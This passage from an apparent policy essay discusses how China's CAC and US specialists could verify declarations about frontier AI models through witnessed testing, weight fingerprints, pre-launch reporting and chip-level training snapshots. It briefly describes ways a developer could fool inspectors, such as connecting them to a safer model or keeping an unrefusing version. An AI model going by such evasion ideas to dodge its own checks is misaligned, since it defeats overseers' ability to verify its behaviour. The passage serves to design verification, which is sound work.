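Witnessed testing would deal with more of the credibility problem. American specialists could watch their Chinese counterparts test a model in Shanghai, submit some of the questions and take home the scores but not the weights. They would want to see technicians compute the fingerprint on the computer that ran the model. Otherwise the host could show them the right file but connect them to a safer model on another computer.

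The US and British AI institutes tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026, but allies testing a third country's model face fewer difficulties than rivals testing each other's. The Shanghai AI Laboratory is an obvious candidate to take part in joint testing for the Chinese side. But a developer would be reluctant to show the internal material that Triolo considers necessary for a thorough evaluation to its own government, let alone to American visitors. The visitors might have to accept a shallower test, and any declaration should then describe the test as limited.

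The laboratory's Chinese competitors might distrust it almost as much as the US government does. The CAC could send officials to supervise, which would at least make clear that the state was taking responsibility for the result.

#### Starting before the public launch

None of this would help with a model that the CAC doesn't know about. For a declaration about frontier risks, companies would have to report their strongest models before using them widely in-house, selling access abroad or publishing the weights. Beijing could base the reporting requirement on something companies can easily recognise, such as the amount of computation in a training run or a score on an agreed cyber test. Using both would be better, since further training can make a model much more dangerous without a large new run.

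A reporting duty would still depend on companies' honesty. Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposes a way to check what they report. Chips in large data centres would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they were working on, and the developer would keep records of how it trained the model. Inspectors could then visit a sample of chips and ask the developer to show that the snapshots came from a training run it had reported. Governments would also need to track where the chips were. This would be a much bigger project than revising the filing form. It would require changes to chips or their software, and countries would have to trust that nobody had secretly tampered with either.

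The CAC could make some of the simpler changes alone, without a treaty. It could add model fingerprints to its records, ask the companies with the strongest models for dangerous-capability results, and start publishing test dates and versions. The first two changes would be useful to the CAC even if the talks with Washington failed. Fingerprints, for example, would let it check whether the model on people's phones was the one its officials had approved.

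With agreed tests and foreign witnesses, Beijing could eventually make a much better declaration about biological weapons than the specimen in the table. It might declare that on 3 March, while American specialists watched, Chinese testers put 400 agreed requests to the model with a certain fingerprint, and that the model refused 391 with its filters and then 352 without them. Washington could confirm each of those details with its own witnesses, but it still couldn't know whether the company kept another version that refused nothing.
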